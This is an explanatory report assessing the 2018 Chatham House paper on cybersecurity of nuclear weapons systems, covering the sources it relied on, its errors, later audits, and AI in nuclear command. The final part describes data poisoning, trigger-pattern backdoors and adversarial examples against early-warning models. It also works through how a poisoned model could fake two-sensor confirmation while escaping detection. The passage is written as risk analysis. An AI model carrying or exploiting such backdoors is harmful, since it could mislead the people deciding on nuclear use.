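# The 2018 Chatham House Report on Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity and Its Bearing on AI in Nuclear Command

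## What did the report examine, and how does nuclear command work?

*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018) is a 24-page research paper by Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London. It examines what could happen if someone tampered with the computers, data links and bought-in parts that nuclear weapons now depend on. Unal, a research fellow, had worked in strategic analysis at NATO. Lewis, a nuclear physicist, was research director of the institute's international security department and had earlier directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva.

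Engineers built the first nuclear weapons systems when computers were in their infancy, and they gave little thought to malicious interference. States have since added digital components, often to old equipment. Unal and Lewis argued that this makes old dangers worse, such as a launch nobody intended or a leader deciding on bad information. They did not argue that it had created a new kind of nuclear danger, or that new technology is the main danger, so their claim was more modest than the headlines that followed. They concluded that "cyber risk reduction is actually about nuclear risk reduction". In Washington, "nuclear risk reduction" usually covers crisis hotlines, launch notifications and other measures less formal than arms control, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) explains. If Unal and Lewis are right, it should also cover measures such as a rule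 on where a missile contractor buys its chips.

### From a warning to an order

Much of the paper concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and direct nuclear forces. Unal and Lewis took most of their examples from the United States, which publishes far more about its system than other nuclear states do. Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe the basic requirement as "always/never" in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. A president's order must always get through, whatever the damage, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without such an order. These requirements can conflict, because every extra channel that helps an order arrive must also be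 guarded.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what happens if Russia launches a missile from a silo. Infrared sensors on US satellites detect the heat of the rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send the result to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado Springs; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Within minutes, teams at NORAD and STRATCOM tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way.

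The next sensors to detect a missile would be the United States' five large warning radars, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. With a range of about 3,000 miles, they could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. They are valuable because they work differently from the satellites. Sunlight glinting off cloud may cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it will not produce a missile track on radar. This is the idea behind dual phenomenology, the rule that at least two independent kinds of sensor must confirm a warning of attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the official wording as "two independent information sources using different physical principles".

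Unal and Lewis presented dual phenomenology as a precondition for authorizing any use of nuclear weapons, citing a 1983 newspaper article. Knight-Boyle's timeline suggests the requirement is looser, because the president might hear of a possible attack minutes after launch, before radars could detect it, and under that pressure might order a launch without waiting for them. The rule therefore seems to govern how the warning centers reach their assessment without limiting what the president may do with it.

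The satellites and radars rely on different physics, but a single warning system collects and compares their data, which is what worried Unal and Lewis. They wrote that if an attacker interfered with the communications, leaders might issue an order without sufficient information. At the least, interference with a few key points in the warning system would make leaders lose confidence in the double check.

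A warning that looks serious leads to a conference call that brings in senior leaders, the secretary of defense and STRATCOM. Unal and Lewis called it a missile threat conference. The routine is old, though its name has varied: *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, has the Pentagon opening a "Missile Display Conference". On the evening of 14 March 1980, US sensors detected launches from the Kurile Islands, in the Soviet far east. Such launches were not unusual, but the range of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon center convened a Threat Assessment Conference and ended it five minutes later, once it was clear that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, which is Soviet territory. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported this the next day to Zbigniew Brzezinski,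 President Carter's national security adviser, and added that he had joined the call within a minute.

Today the call would normally start with advisers and work up toward the president. In a massive surprise attack, though, the officer in charge at the Pentagon center or the STRATCOM commander would probably bring in the president immediately. When the president wants to discuss strike options, the Pentagon officer opens a separate, formal nuclear decision conference.

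A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide what to do. The options are in a book of prepared plans inside the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries close to the president at all times. The president can pick a plan, ask STRATCOM for a different one if time allows, or wait, and does not need anyone else's agreement.

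The system checks that an order comes from the president, who reads out codes from a card known as the "biscuit" to prove his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon. The codes do not launch weapons by themselves. The officers then turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message and send it to missile crews, submarines and bombers. In the Minuteman control center described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, an alarm alerts the crew to the message. Unal and Lewis also pointed to Permissive Action Links, the locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code, and to the arrangements for managing those codes.

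Submarines are hard to reach because ordinary radio hardly penetrates seawater. Unal and Lewis described a one-way link at extremely low frequency, whose very long waves can reach a submerged boat. To reply, the crew has to surface or raise an antenna in shallow water, which may reveal the boat's position. Their source for the link was a web page from 2004, and it is dated. The 2026 *Defense Primer* identifies the relay to submarines as an aircraft, the E-6B Mercury, which the Navy intends to replace with the E-130J Phoenix II. Unal and Lewis also reported, without citing a source, that as a safeguard a US submarine must surface and validate any launch order that comes at an unexpected time.

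### A system under reconstruction

Nobody outside government seems to have a firm count of the systems in NC3. In January 2026, a Congressional Research Service primer reported that "some estimate" there are 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The edition from eight months earlier, *Defense Primer* (2025), gave the figure as 204. The Pentagon is unlikely to have fielded 46 new systems in between, so the number is best read as "a couple of hundred". Cortino and Murphy write of over 250 components and call NC3 a patchwork, built up over decades by separate programs without an overall design.

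Most of these components are due for replacement. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernizing NC3 from 2025 through 2034. New infrared satellites will replace the current warning satellites, with the first launch now planned for 2026 after a delay. New communications satellites and a new airborne command post, the E-4C, are due to follow, though the aircraft won't arrive before the mid-2030s. The Sentinel missile, which will replace Minuteman III, is also behind schedule. Cortino and Murphy give 2029 for the first Sentinel missiles, but Losey (2026) reported in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that the Air Force had already moved the date to the early 2030s.

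The system was already becoming more digital when Unal and Lewis wrote the Chatham House paper, and this program continues that shift. According to Cortino and Murphy, the new communications rely increasingly on internet-like networks and digital services, which may or may not have been proven in wartime.

### The vocabulary of attack

The paper uses several terms from computer security. Data manipulation means altering the information that a system or its operators receive. If someone had changed the predicted landing point of that 1980 missile from Kamchatka to Oregon, operators would have seen a false track for a real missile. Jamming stops information from arriving. In the cyber sense Unal and Lewis had in mind, an attacker floods a link, such as the one between a command post and a launch center, with junk traffic so that a genuine order cannot get through.

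In spoofing, an attacker creates false information that appears to come from a legitimate source, such as a false warning of a missile attack. Something similar happened by accident at NORAD on 9 November 1979, when a training tape left in a computer made its screens show an imaginary Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of imaginary missiles at 1,400. Unal and Lewis put it at 200 in an earlier piece that drew on the memoir of former defense secretary William Perry. They used the incident to illustrate one form a cyberattack could take, which is a fair comparison, though no attacker was involved.

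An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could interact with a system. A submarine that takes in weather updates has one more such point than a submarine that takes none. (Unal and Lewis defined the term more narrowly, as the number of vulnerabilities in a system or network. That leaves out the points where nobody has yet found a flaw.)

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. The standard example is Iran's uranium enrichment program, which kept the computers controlling its centrifuges off the internet but was still infected by the Stuxnet malware through a thumb drive. Even a submarine, which appears completely isolated while submerged, must eventually dock for maintenance, when people bring aboard equipment that could carry malware.

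### How Unal and Lewis worked

The paper grew out of a chapter that Unal and Lewis wrote for *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks*, a volume that Borrie, Caughley and Wan (2017) edited and UNIDIR published in April 2017. Disarmament Insight's *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017), a blog post of 7 April, announced a symposium with the contributors in Geneva on 10 April. Unal and Lewis reused the chapter's list of 13 vulnerable areas almost word for word in the Chatham House paper, but their tone hardened a little. They had written in 2017 that technical defenses, air gaps and good training might be enough to prevent serious harm, though they expected some theft of information, but in the 2018 paper they told states to stop relying on air gaps.

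Chatham House held a meeting in July 2017, between the two publications, for specialists in nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Heather Roff and Austin Long prepared papers for it, and Unal and Lewis acknowledged that its findings contributed to their own. No footnote credits a particular point to the meeting, so readers cannot tell which points came from it. The footnotes cite open sources: newspapers, the trade press, think-tank studies, government audits and a few declassified documents. Most of these sources are American, as Unal and Lewis say in a note to their section on command and control.

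Unal and Lewis acknowledged other limits as well. They did not rank the routes of attack by seriousness because, they reasoned, any one that succeeded could compromise an entire system. That is defensible as a warning, but it gives a defense ministry little help in deciding what to fix first, and they themselves called for a later study to grade the threats. They had very little information on nuclear states other than the United States, and they left interviews with current and former officials to future research. The paper does not answer the question they most wanted to ask those officials, which was whether the people who would make the decision know enough about how far their own systems can be trusted.

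### January 2018

The paper was published at midnight on 11 January 2018, and the British press covered it the same day. The Times ran its story under the headline "Cyber attack could trigger nuclear strike in error", and the business site Verdict opened its article with the 1983 film *WarGames*. The specialist press mostly relayed the findings. Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons' cyber attack risk relatively high, says report* quoted the paper at length but no outside experts, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Nuke Weapon Systems at Risk From Cyber-Attacks* highlighted the 13 areas and the exposure of private contractors.

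The Ministry of Defence took about 14 hours to respond, then declared "absolute confidence" in the measures protecting the British deterrent without addressing any of the paper's points. Readers of The Times, whose comments Verdict collected, raised sharper objections. One asked how Chatham House staff could assess systems whose details are top secret, which is a real weakness of all public work on the subject. Another dismissed the paper as scaremongering because command systems are physically isolated in submarines and bunkers, a belief that Unal and Lewis had set out to question.

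Unal (2018) returned to the subject at the end of March in *Cyber Armageddon*, writing that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities" and physical or virtual access to closed networks. The January paper had already named other states as the biggest threat, but it also listed hackers, criminal gangs and terrorists, and a reader of that month's headlines could easily have missed that it ranked states first.

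## Which weaknesses did the report find, and how good is its evidence?

Unal and Lewis listed 13 areas of a nuclear weapons system that an attacker might be able to reach. They did not group them, but the areas fall into four kinds:

- Communications: links between command centers, links from command posts to missiles and launch platforms, links between allied command centers, and telemetry (the readings a missile sends back about its own flight).
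- Sensor and targeting data: the centers that gather and interpret intelligence, the targeting information that crews load before launch, real-time targeting data from satellites and from ground stations, and weather data.
- Platforms: the position data that a submarine or other launch platform needs, and robotic autonomous systems.
- Laboratories and transport: digital equipment in weapons laboratories and assembly plants, and in transport.

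Ten of the 13 weaknesses concern information that somebody sends, receives or interprets, so the report is mostly about people making decisions with bad information and much less about a hacker launching a missile.

### Corrupted data

Dual phenomenology checks for missiles with two kinds of sensor and relies on their errors being independent. To use invented figures, if a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the false alarms are unrelated, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. But the two streams of data pass through shared links and computers before anyone compares them. If an attacker reached that shared part on one day in 10,000 and made both streams show the same missiles, the double check would fail about a hundred times as often, and better sensors would hardly help.

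This calculation reflects the logic behind Unal and Lewis's worry, though they did not do it themselves. The key points they named in the US warning system include the sensors and the intelligence, weather and space control centers. They thought satellites were more exposed than ground radars because so much depends on the data link. Their reasoning about radars is thin. They wrote that radars rely on electronic beams and are therefore open to manipulation "through cyber means", but deceiving a radar's beam is traditional electronic warfare, which is different from breaking into the computer behind the radar.

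The report also describes malware that stays dormant until a particular event, such as the arrival of a launch order. A government might never discover it, so it could not be sure in peacetime whether its own weapons would work.

### Suppliers and chips

Private companies do much of the work of developing and managing nuclear weapons in the United States and Britain. Unal and Lewis called this "a relatively ungoverned space". Companies often keep a back door in their software to fix bugs later, and an intruder who finds it can use it too. Contracts specify digital parts that may be obsolete or compromised before the work is finished. Most countries also buy their computer chips on the world market. Someone who tampered with a chip during design or production could make it leak data while seeming to work normally, corrupt the data it holds, or stop working. Borja and Ramana, researchers at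 the University of British Columbia, added that even a country with its own chip factories will probably equip them with foreign machinery, and that hidden features are almost impossible to detect once in the hardware.

Unal and Lewis cited Forbes and the BBC for breaches at General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman in 2010, an attack on Lockheed Martin in 2011, and the case of a Chinese businessman whom a US court sent to prison in 2016 for helping hackers steal military information from Boeing. These incidents show that hackers target defense contractors, but none shows a tampered part reaching an American or British nuclear weapon. Unal and Lewis attributed the shortage of public evidence to companies keeping quiet about breaches for fear of lawsuits, a falling share price and a damaged reputation. That's plausible, but it means outsiders can conclude little from the companies' silence either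 way.

### Old software, maintenance and air gaps

The paper's third group of weaknesses concerns software and the people who maintain it. Weapons stay in service for decades, and their software ages. Malware can get in during maintenance, and poorly trained staff are easy targets. The usual remedy is frequent updates, but Borja and Ramana explained that these are hard to apply to missiles because the United States expects its missiles to be ready continuously and crews need permission from above before they do maintenance. A known flaw can therefore remain unfixed much longer in a missile than in an office computer.

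Unal and Lewis's main evidence against relying on air gaps was Stuxnet, which entered Iran's enrichment plant on a thumb drive. The case proves that malware can cross an air gap. Their other examples came from laboratories. In 2016, for instance, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used the sound of an isolated computer's cooling fans to extract data from it. That experiment showed a way to steal secrets, not a way to insert a false warning or order.

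### Testing the cases

Only one of the paper's five main cases, the foreign parts in a North Korean rocket, is based on an official investigation. For the other four, Unal and Lewis relied on newspapers, technology news sites and an opinion piece.

The most dramatic claim is that the United States hacked North Korea's missile program and caused test failures. Unal and Lewis hedged it with "is reported to have". It came from a March 2017 New York Times story by David Sanger and William Broad, which also ran in The Irish Times as *America's secret 'cyberwar' against North Korean missiles*. The story drew on interviews with officials of the Obama and Trump administrations and on obscure public records. According to the story, President Obama ordered more cyber and electronic strikes in early 2014, and North Korean missiles soon began to fail at a remarkable pace. Its main statistic was an 88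 percent failure rate for one type, the intermediate-range Musudan. Sanger and Broad also reported that some experts blamed manufacturing errors or incompetence.

Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile analyst (not Patricia Lewis of Chatham House), counted North Korea's launches of every missile type in *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, a 2017 article for Foreign Policy. Of the 66 missiles launched since the start of 2014, 51 succeeded. Twelve of the 15 failures involved four new systems, where an engineer would expect them, and the older Scud and Nodong missiles worked well. Nine of the first ten launches of the American Redstone also failed, without any hacking.

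Schiller and Hayes (2017) examined the missiles' engineering in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*. A Scud has no software to infect in its guidance system, which is mechanical and close to that of the German V-2 of the Second World War. The Musudan probably descends from a Soviet missile of the 1960s and may well use mechanical guidance too. Their argument is strong against hacking of the guidance system but weaker against jamming or physically defective parts. Jeffrey Lewis himself thought the United States was probably trying to get into North Korean networks. An attempt seems likely, but there is no good public evidence that it brought down missiles.

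These accounts also suggest that Stuxnet's effect was limited, since Iran recovered from it. Sanger and Broad reported that the malware was effective for several years, but they called the Iranian plant a relatively easy target because the attackers could strike the same place repeatedly. Jeffrey Lewis thought Stuxnet had slowed enrichment by a few months.

The foreign parts are much better documented. After North Korea's Unha-3 rocket flew in 2012, investigators examined the debris. Unal and Lewis cited a newspaper account of the UN findings, which traced components to Britain, the United States and South Korea. They also cited a 2017 report by the UN Security Council's panel of experts, which identified more imported items, such as pressure transmitters. They concluded that the missile program was clearly open to infiltration through its suppliers. The debris showed that the rocket contained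 foreign parts, but not whether anyone had tampered with them. Work by Schiller and Hayes also complicates that conclusion, because they judged from the Unha's first stage that the rocket too used some form of Scud guidance, which malware cannot affect.

The alleged hacking of a German Patriot battery in Turkey in 2015 is the weakest of the five examples. Unal and Lewis took it from two technology news sites, The Hacker News and Computerworld, and the Computerworld headline was a question: "Did hackers remotely execute 'unexplained' commands". Patriot is also a conventional air-defense system, so even if the story is true, it would show that a modern missile battery can be vulnerable to hacking and would apply to nuclear weapons only by analogy.

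The claim about the Minuteman silos is less well sourced than it looks. Unal and Lewis wrote that "a report issued by the Obama administration" had revealed weaknesses in the silos' internet connections, but they cited an opinion piece by Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and a founder of the anti-nuclear group Global Zero. In that piece, which also appeared in Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, Blair mentioned no published report. He attributed the finding to officials involved in an investigation that Obama ordered after crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly an hour in 2010 because of a badly installed circuit card. Investigators found a flaw that could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance and disable them for days or weeks, but not launch them. Blair described it as a weakness the government had already fixed.

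Blair's article may also be where the report got its unsourced claim about submarines surfacing to validate an unexpected launch order. Blair described a firewall breach in the mid-1990s that could have given outsiders control of a naval transmitter in Maine. The Navy responded by requiring crews to verify any unexpected launch order through a second source, though Blair did not mention surfacing.

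The Windows XP case concerns HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, a new British aircraft carrier. The Guardian reported in June 2017 that the ship had the outdated system in its control room. The carrier does not carry Britain's nuclear weapons, but critics made the same complaint about the Trident submarines, which do. Unal and Lewis fairly reported the Ministry of Defence's reply that its systems were up to date, and cited a Wired article that cast doubt on the original story. They also noted that the 2017 WannaCry ransomware had mostly hit machines running the newer Windows 7. Given these footnotes, the example supports little beyond the sensible point that ships outlast their software.

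Some of the paper's evidence is firmer, though less vivid. Unal and Lewis cited 2008 and 2009 audits by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found weaknesses in how the network at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, checked users' identities and encrypted sensitive information.

### Two errors and a count

Unal and Lewis wrongly credited WikiLeaks with revealing Presidential Policy Directive 20, Obama's secret order on cyber operations. The Guardian published it in June 2013. Greenwald and MacAskill reported in *Obama Orders US to Draw Up Overseas Target List for Cyber-Attacks* that the newspaper had obtained the directive, and SecurityWeek's *Obama Ordered Draft List of Cyber Targets Overseas* linked the story to the documents Edward Snowden had leaked. EPIC (2013), a privacy group whose freedom of information request for the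 directive had been refused, also credited the Guardian. The mistake is minor, because the document is genuine and the passage Unal and Lewis quoted matches the Guardian's.

The report makes a more substantive error about submarine radio, which it should have got right because it discusses how orders might fail to reach submarines. Although it was published in 2018, it describes extremely low frequency radio as a system that the United States uses. The US Navy's *Navy Announces Plan to Shut Down ELF Communications System* (2004) gave 30 September 2004 as the closing date for both transmitter sites, in Wisconsin and Michigan. The report relied on a web page from seven months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program*. The Navy moved to 12 very low frequency transmitters around the world, according to ENN's *Navy to Shut Down Sub Radio Transmitters*.

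Then there is the arithmetic. Unal and Lewis wrote that nine nuclear states make for at least 18 scenarios with an aggressor and a defender. The figure looks like nine times two, with each state counted once in each role and no opponent specified. Nine states form 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs. India hacking China is a different problem from China hacking India, so if attacker and defender are distinct there are 9 × 8 = 72 scenarios. Third parties add many more. Blair asked whether a foreign agent could launch one country's missiles at another, and three nuclear states can fill the roles of hacker, unwitting launcher and target in 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways. Eighteen is correct as a minimum, but so loose that it is no use for planning. (Many of the 72 are far-fetched, such as France against Britain, so a planner would want a shortlist anyway.)

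### What other reviews found

*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), published in September by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, is the closest comparison. It reports on a study group of former officials, military leaders and specialists. The group started work in 2016 and analyzed its main scenarios in June 2017, before the Chatham House paper appeared, so the two projects reached similar conclusions largely in parallel, although NTI drew on earlier Chatham House work about nuclear near misses.

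NTI's four scenarios were a false warning, a loss of communications in a crisis, malicious code from the supply chain, and the theft of a weapon after a cyberattack on its security systems. The first three closely match concerns in the Chatham House paper. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer went further than that paper in judging which scenarios were likely. They thought a false warning would most plausibly come from a third party or a non-state group, because a hostile state would have more reason to hide a real attack than to fake one. They considered a forged launch order less credible than the other dangers. They also pointed out, as Unal and Lewis had not, that a false but believable claim to have planted malware in the supply chain could damage confidence as much as the malware itself.

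Their evidence has the same gap, though. They stated that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, and they argued mostly from accidents. In 1980 a faulty chip produced a false warning of Soviet missiles, and in 2003 a computer worm shut down safety displays at an Ohio nuclear power station for five hours. Such accidents show that a system can fail in a certain way, but not how easily an attacker could cause the same failure on purpose.

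GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (October 2018), which looked at weapons across the Defense Department, came closer to that because it could draw on actual tests. Borja and Ramana recounted that testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in systems under development, and in some cases had taken control and worked largely undetected. Clark noted in *Document* (2018), a summary for the legal affairs site Lawfare, that program officials had nonetheless been confident their systems were secure. GAO's auditors confirmed that they had studied nuclear weapons among other systems, but the report did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot tell which flaws, if any, were in the nuclear weapons.

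GAO's later report *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) examined whether the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains US warheads, followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as deciding who is responsible for it. For the computers that run factory machinery and building controls, NNSA had not fully put any of the six in place. Three of its seven site contractors did not believe their contract required them to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity. This finding is the best official support for Unal and Lewis's claims about suppliers, and considerably stronger than their own examples.

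GAO's follow-up, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), reported that NNSA was far from knowing what it had to protect. Officials thought there could be hundreds of thousands of factory and building systems across its sites. By May 2023, only the Nevada site had broken its most critical capability down into systems, assessed the risk to each and identified fixes. NNSA had also found that it lacked realistic models of how someone might attack its weapons.

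GAO now lists all nine of its 2022 recommendations as implemented. It cites, among other things, a 2023 strategy for the digital parts of warheads and a 2024 directive that requires contractors to monitor their subcontractors. Most of this is new policy and guidance, though, and it is harder to know how well subcontractors follow it.

### A better-protected core

These audits cover warheads and the places that make them, but not the warning sensors and command links of NC3, where corrupted data would do the most harm and public evidence is scarcest. Much of the evidence in the Chatham House paper has the same limitation, since it comes from a contractor's office network, an air-defense battery and an aircraft carrier rather than from the system that carries a president's order.

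There is good reason to think that this core is harder to attack. In its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Trump administration declared NC3 "assured and effective", while acknowledging new cyber threats to it. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could only have been true when officials wrote it, but they too described the warning systems as well protected, and noted that many key weapon components come from secure factories. Old equipment also helps. Borja and Ramana pointed out that the floppy disks still in use then were a nuisance to maintain but poorly suited to malware because they held so little data.

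Unal conceded much of this two months after the paper came out, in the article containing the phrase "extraordinary state-level capabilities". She wrote that attackers could get in only by exploiting a range of weaknesses, perhaps with help from an insider who had planted malware months or years in advance. This is compatible with the January paper, which called the likelihood of *attempted* attacks "relatively high" but gave no odds of success. However, it suggests that criminal gangs and lone hackers are a minor threat to the core, and that only a handful of governments pose a serious one.

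Part of the protection comes from old equipment and will shrink as the United States replaces that equipment. NNSA officials told GAO that the older warheads contain little digital technology that is at risk. The new designs, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

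## What does AI add to these weaknesses?

Unal and Lewis gave AI only a few paragraphs in the Chatham House paper. They expected it to help defend nuclear systems as well as complicate them. Their main worry was that states might delegate decisions to systems that learn from experience instead of following responses programmed in advance. People might then accept the systems' output without questioning it, a tendency called automation bias. Unal and Lewis thought the same problem could arise when machines rely on other machines. They wanted people to keep responsibility for decisions, because human judgment had proved vital in past nuclear near misses.

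These concerns are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Unal and Lewis quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and connected it to Russian work on a device that imitates jets, rockets or a missile attack. The device is electronic warfare equipment, and they gave no sign that it uses AI.

Unal and Lewis's one concrete example of an autonomous nuclear weapon is wrong. They wrote that Russia had developed an autonomous submarine, code-named Kanyon by the Pentagon, that could launch nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. Kanyon, now called Poseidon, is a large nuclear-powered torpedo that carries its own warhead and does not launch missiles. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published a month after the paper, called it an "undersea autonomous torpedo". Unal and Lewis could have known it was a torpedo, since a Daily Telegraph headline had described a leaked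 Russian "doomsday torpedo" in November 2015. They relied on a blog called Fanatical Futurist and on a story from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, whose headline was about a drone control system for destroyers.

The mistake weakens their argument. A torpedo that steers itself across an ocean is a poor example of a machine deciding on nuclear use, because people still decide whether to release it. It does carry other risks, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that uncrewed nuclear weapons could make accidents and miscalculation more likely. A better example would have been Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to get a launch order through if an attack killed the leadership. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was operational, according to James Johnson in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020),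 though its exact capabilities remain unknown.

### How much AI is in nuclear command now?

In the United States, the clearest public link between AI and NC3 is a plan to connect the armed forces' data. The three pillars of the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control are "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that AI belongs mainly to "make sense", where it would sort and analyze incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into this wider network.

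The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was vaguer, listing "advancing decision support technology" among its plans for NC3. Johnson took this to include machine learning, as did Pavel Karasev of the Russian Academy of Sciences in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020). But Karasev noted that no state's nuclear doctrine yet mentioned putting AI into nuclear command. Johnson found no unambiguous evidence in open sources that China was using AI in its NC3 or planned to do so soon. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* named NC3 and autonomous nuclear weapons as the two areas most likely to take up AI in the near to medium term.

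The public record therefore consists of plans and AI programs close to NC3 that might affect it. It doesn't show a machine-learning model judging whether missiles are heading for the United States, so the first of the two dangers below concerns a system that may not exist yet.

### A model inside the system

The most careful public account of that danger is Avin and Amadae's *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (2019), an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They started from the "always/never" requirement. Any computer whose failure could hide an attack from leaders, block an authorized launch or permit an unauthorized one belongs to the "trusted computing base", the set of parts that must work for the whole to be secure. They asked what happens when some of those parts learn their behavior from data.

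In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. Other people can read and test them, and sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of code is free of a certain kind of flaw. With machine learning, developers can examine the learning procedure just as closely, but they have much less insight into what the model has learned. An audit that finds no problems therefore gives less assurance about a model than about ordinary code.

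An attacker could compromise a model while it is still in training by corrupting the data it learns from, so that it later behaves wrongly. This is called data poisoning. In one version, which Karasev described as a "cognitive bomb," the model works normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, and then gives the response the attacker wanted. This resembles the dormant malware that worried Unal and Lewis, except that there is no separate malicious code to find.

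The attacker could instead leave the model alone and craft an input, called an adversarial example, that makes it give a wrong answer. Very small changes to an image can be enough. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, imagined a state whose target-recognition system mistakes an airliner for a military aircraft because of altered images unlikely to fool a human. Avin and Amadae wrote that several years of heavy research had produced no robust solution.

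Autonomous systems are also hard to isolate. The standard way to protect a computer is to remove functions, restrict inputs or disconnect it from networks. But a system that has to perceive its surroundings and respond in complex ways needs many inputs, often including networked ones, and cutting them off to make it safer would stop it from doing its job.

There has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so an early-warning model would have to train almost entirely on simulated data, which Johnson considered extremely risky. The simulator would give attackers another target, and defenders would have no real attack to check its results against. Bad data can do harm even without an attacker. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN that was meant to warn leaders of a surprise US nuclear strike. Its input data was often biased, and according to Johnson,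 its output fed the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first and win.

Avin and Amadae thought that militaries were more likely to introduce machine learning in NC3's peripheral systems than at its core, where officials knew the dangers and had improved security. Their examples include satellites that relay images and messages, simulators for planning strategy, and the networks that bring news to civilian officials. Many such systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which is known as entanglement. Because people don't usually think of these systems as nuclear, they get less security scrutiny, and an attacker may not know that they have a nuclear role. Avin and Amadae admitted that it is hard to describe how a break-in to a peripheral system would lead to an unauthorized launch. It is easier to see how one could give a leader a false picture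 of events.

### One model, two sensors

A hypothetical case shows how a corrupted model could affect dual phenomenology. Suppose a warning center installs a model that combines satellite and radar feeds and gives officers a single probability that an attack is under way. The designers have good reason to combine the feeds, because the model may detect faint signs that anyone looking at only one feed would miss.

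Before the model was introduced, a separate team judged each feed, so an attacker had to corrupt both feeds to create a convincing false alarm. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 100 chance of success, both succeed 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that someone has poisoned the simulated attacks used to train the model, so that it treats one rare pattern in the satellite data as near-proof of an attack, whatever the radar shows. The pattern appears while the radar shows an empty sky, and the model puts the probability of an attack at 97 percent. The officers know that the model uses both sensors, so they take this figure as confirmation by both. The attacker had to succeed only once, so if the chance of corrupting the model is also 1 in 100, a false alarm of this kind is about 100 times as likely as before. To add no more than the original 1 in 10,000, the model would have to be 100 times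 as hard to corrupt as either feed.

A corrupted model would also be harder to catch than a corrupted data link. Tampering with a link changes the data, so technicians can compare what the radar recorded with what arrived. With a corrupted model, the data from both sensors is genuine and only the interpretation is false. A backup would not help if NORAD and STRATCOM ran copies of the same model, since both would make the same mistake. The attacker could also train the model to overlook real missiles. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's reasoning suggests that a hostile state would probably find this more useful than a false alarm.

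The calculation assumes that officers see only the final figure. If they can also see the radar's empty screen, they may overrule the model, and the second sensor still provides some protection. How much it provides depends on automation bias. According to the research Johnson reviewed, people are slow to trust a machine, but as it proves reliable they come to trust it even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Having a human in the loop does not seem to prevent this, because people who share a task with a machine tend to make less effort, much as they do when working in a group.

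US Army investigators found that automation bias contributed to incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft. Patriot is therefore a much better example of automation bias than of hacking, which is what Unal and Lewis used it to illustrate. People who had been warned about the bias and trained to resist it made fewer errors of some kinds. But NORAD's operators would have to apply that training quickly, because according to Johnson and Krabill they have under three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack.

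AI may still be worth using in nuclear command. Karasev pointed out that Russia's posture allows it to launch on warning of an attack, so better analysis of sensor data could make a mistaken launch less likely. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green thought that autonomous systems, used properly, could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. A warning model might well prevent more accidental errors than it caused. But while engineers can estimate the rate of such errors from tests, they can't estimate the risk of sabotage the same way, because it depends on an opponent who may be waiting for the worst moment.

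### Cheaper attacks on systems without AI

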